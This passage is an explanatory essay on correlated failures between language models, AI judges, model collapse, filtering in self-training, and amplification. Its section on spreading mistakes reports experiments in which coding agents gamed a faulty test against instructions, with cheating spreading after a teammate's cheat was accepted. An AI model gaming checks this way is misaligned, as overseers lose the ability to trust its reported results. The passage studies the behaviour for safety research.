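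The 60% is a fraction of the questions that both models get wrong, while the shared fraction s in the calculation above is a fraction of all the errors one model makes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, both are wrong on 4%, and they give the same answer on 60% of those. They then share a wrong answer on 2.4% of all questions, which is about a quarter of each model's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong, which gives 15% in this example.

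Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If two models with that accuracy match on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to equally accurate models from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models are now old, and the study covers only multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

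Voting can't produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. *MMLU-Pro*, a test with more than 12,000 questions, has 160 that all 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) answered incorrectly. Any majority vote among those models would therefore get at least about 1.3% of the test wrong. On seven of the questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, but a developer training without a key would see only strong agreement.

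Using a second model as a judge has the same problem. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' tests, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated more accurate models. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

Differences between models can also help a student learn. When Goel and colleagues trained strong students on weaker models' labels, the students gained more on tasks where they initially differed more from their supervisor. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the weak supervisors. Part of the gain came from questions that the supervisor answered correctly but the student got wrong even when trained on correct labels instead. If successive teachers and students become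 more alike, they have less to learn from each other.

### Mistakes that spread by example

Copies can also come to share errors by seeing each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it. Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7% of those working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

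If three agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, a majority of them would cheat about 1.4% of the time. After all three had seen a cheat accepted, the same calculation gives 99%. In reliability amplification, copies of an agent talk before they vote, so the method could create the shared errors it is meant to remove.

Discussion can also stop a mistake from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheat in the shared record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One honest warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated despite a warning. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

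The effect varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary work.

No model's parameters changed during these experiments, so the cheating would not necessarily persist. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In large networks where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

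Training could remove this natural break. A self-training loop that keeps every program that passes the visible tests would also keep the ones that cheat, and the next model would learn them as correct answers. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misbehaviour. A developer can reduce the risk by accepting only programs that pass tests the agents can't see.

### Model collapse

Errors can also accumulate in a simpler loop, where each model trains on text or images that the previous one generated. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) describes a demonstration by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) that uses a bell curve. A program estimates the curve's centre and spread from real data points, draws the same number of new points from the estimated curve, and estimates again from those. After many rounds,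 the estimated spread shrinks to zero and the estimated centre drifts from the true one.

The spread shrinks because random errors multiply. If one estimate of the variance is 10% too low and the next is 10% higher than the one before it, the result is 0.9 × 1.1, or 99% of the true value. With 100 points per round, the variance typically falls to about 36% of its true value after 100 rounds, and to less than a ten-thousandth after 1,000. The error in each round is small, but errors accumulate because later rounds have no real data to correct them.

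Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers need not throw away the original data. They studied linear regression, in which each model learns d weights from T examples with random noise of variance σ². The first model trains on real data, and each later model trains on labels from earlier ones. After n models, the expected squared error is

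Replacing the data each time: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Keeping all the data: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When the developer keeps all the data, the labels from round i make up only 1/i of the collection at that point, so their noise contributes 1/i² to the squared error. In an intermediate case, the developer discards all earlier data each round but has the newest model generate a set as large as the full collection would have been. The error then grows with the logarithm of n. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

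| Number of models | Replace the data | Replace with a growing set | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The error therefore stays bounded only if the original data remain in the collection, however large it grows. Even then, the last model is worse than the first, because the generated labels add noise and no new information. The formulas also cover only random noise that is independent from round to round. Keeping the original labels preserves any consistent mistake in them.

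Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained to write children's stories. When each model trained only on its predecessor's stories, the loss on the original stories rose with every generation, and the later text contained nonsense. When each model trained on the original stories and those of all earlier models, the loss stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the original data need not come from people to have this stabilising effect.

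The results for images were less encouraging. When newly generated faces replaced the earlier training data at each round, the models eventually produced only one kind of face. Keeping the earlier data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses still disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an experiment with a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though the earlier data was kept.

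### Filtering between rounds

Developers can also remove errors before the next model learns them. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested this over many rounds with small models of 14 million parameters. Each model first learned from correct answers to easy problems. It then answered slightly harder ones and trained on its own answers and all the earlier data.

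Some tasks needed no filter. A model that had learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first, reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit numbers as the numbers grew by one digit per round. When numbers were written in the usual order, which makes addition harder for these models, accuracy collapsed within ten rounds. Many of the wrong answers were too short. After Lee and colleagues discarded answers much shorter than others in the same batch, accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits.

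Multiplication was harder. The models began with numbers of up to five digits, and after seven unfiltered rounds they solved only 13.7% of six-digit problems. Lee and colleagues then trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On problems with one five-digit and one six-digit number, the individual models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the filter were right. With both this filter and the length filter, the models reached near-perfect results for nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds.

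Voting worked here because the five models had been trained separately and often made different mistakes. It must also have discarded at least 58% of the problems, since the five models averaged 31% accuracy and four of them could be right on at most 39% of problems. A developer can always generate more arithmetic problems, but a filter like this could remove most of the hard cases from a limited set of legal or medical questions.

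A filter that selects for quality can also reduce variety. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a loop in which people choose their favourites among a model's outputs and the next model trains on those. The outputs converge on what people like most, but the variance of the outputs collapses. Adding real data in every round keeps the process stable, and the outputs still move towards what people prefer.

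### What fresh human data adds

He, Xu and Cheng calculated how much new real data help when a developer can't keep the old data, for instance because privacy law limits how long a company may store it. In each round, the developer collects n new human examples and generates m synthetic ones from the previous model. Training gives the human examples a total weight w and the synthetic ones 1 − w. When the task is to estimate an average, the squared error after many rounds approaches

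(σ²/n) × [w² + k(1 − w)²] / (2w − w²)

where σ² is the variance of the data and k is n/m. This stays finite for any w above zero, however many rounds follow. The best weight is

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

and at that weight, the error is w times what the new human data alone would give. For equal numbers of human and synthetic examples, the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The table compares this approach with simply pooling the two kinds of data.

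| Synthetic examples per human example | Best weight on human data | Error with the best weight | Error with simple pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.095 | 0.50 |

The errors are relative to training on the new human data alone. With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, 1,000 new human examples give the same error as about 1,600 would alone. With 100 synthetic examples for each human one, they give the same error as about 10,500 would, provided the developer can tell the two kinds apart and weights them correctly. The extra information comes from the human examples of earlier rounds, which the previous model partly retains. A developer who could keep all the human examples would have 11,000 after eleven rounds and would not need this method.

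The benefit depends on new information arriving in each round. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) tested five rounds of mixing generated data with real data from the same training set. Error fell at the normal rate as the dataset grew, but the models always did worse than those trained on the real part alone. When real data were scarce, the models still collapsed. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) analyzed models with more parameters than examples and found that fresh real data should always get at least half the weight.

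In iterated amplification, people supply new judgements throughout training, but they base them on the student's answers to subquestions. These judgements can improve how the model splits questions and combines answers. If all copies of the student share a factual error, however, the judgements correct it only if someone checks the fact independently.

The earlier rule shows roughly how much checking that would take. Suppose people correct a share c of the errors in each round. The error then levels off if b · s · (1 − c) is below 1. With three subanswers and half the errors shared, people must correct more than a third of the shared errors. With ten subanswers, they must correct more than 80%. If they picked answers at random, they would have to check more than 80% of the student's answers, and amplification would save few human judgements. Checking only the answers on which copies disagree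 would take less work, but it would miss the errors that all the copies share.
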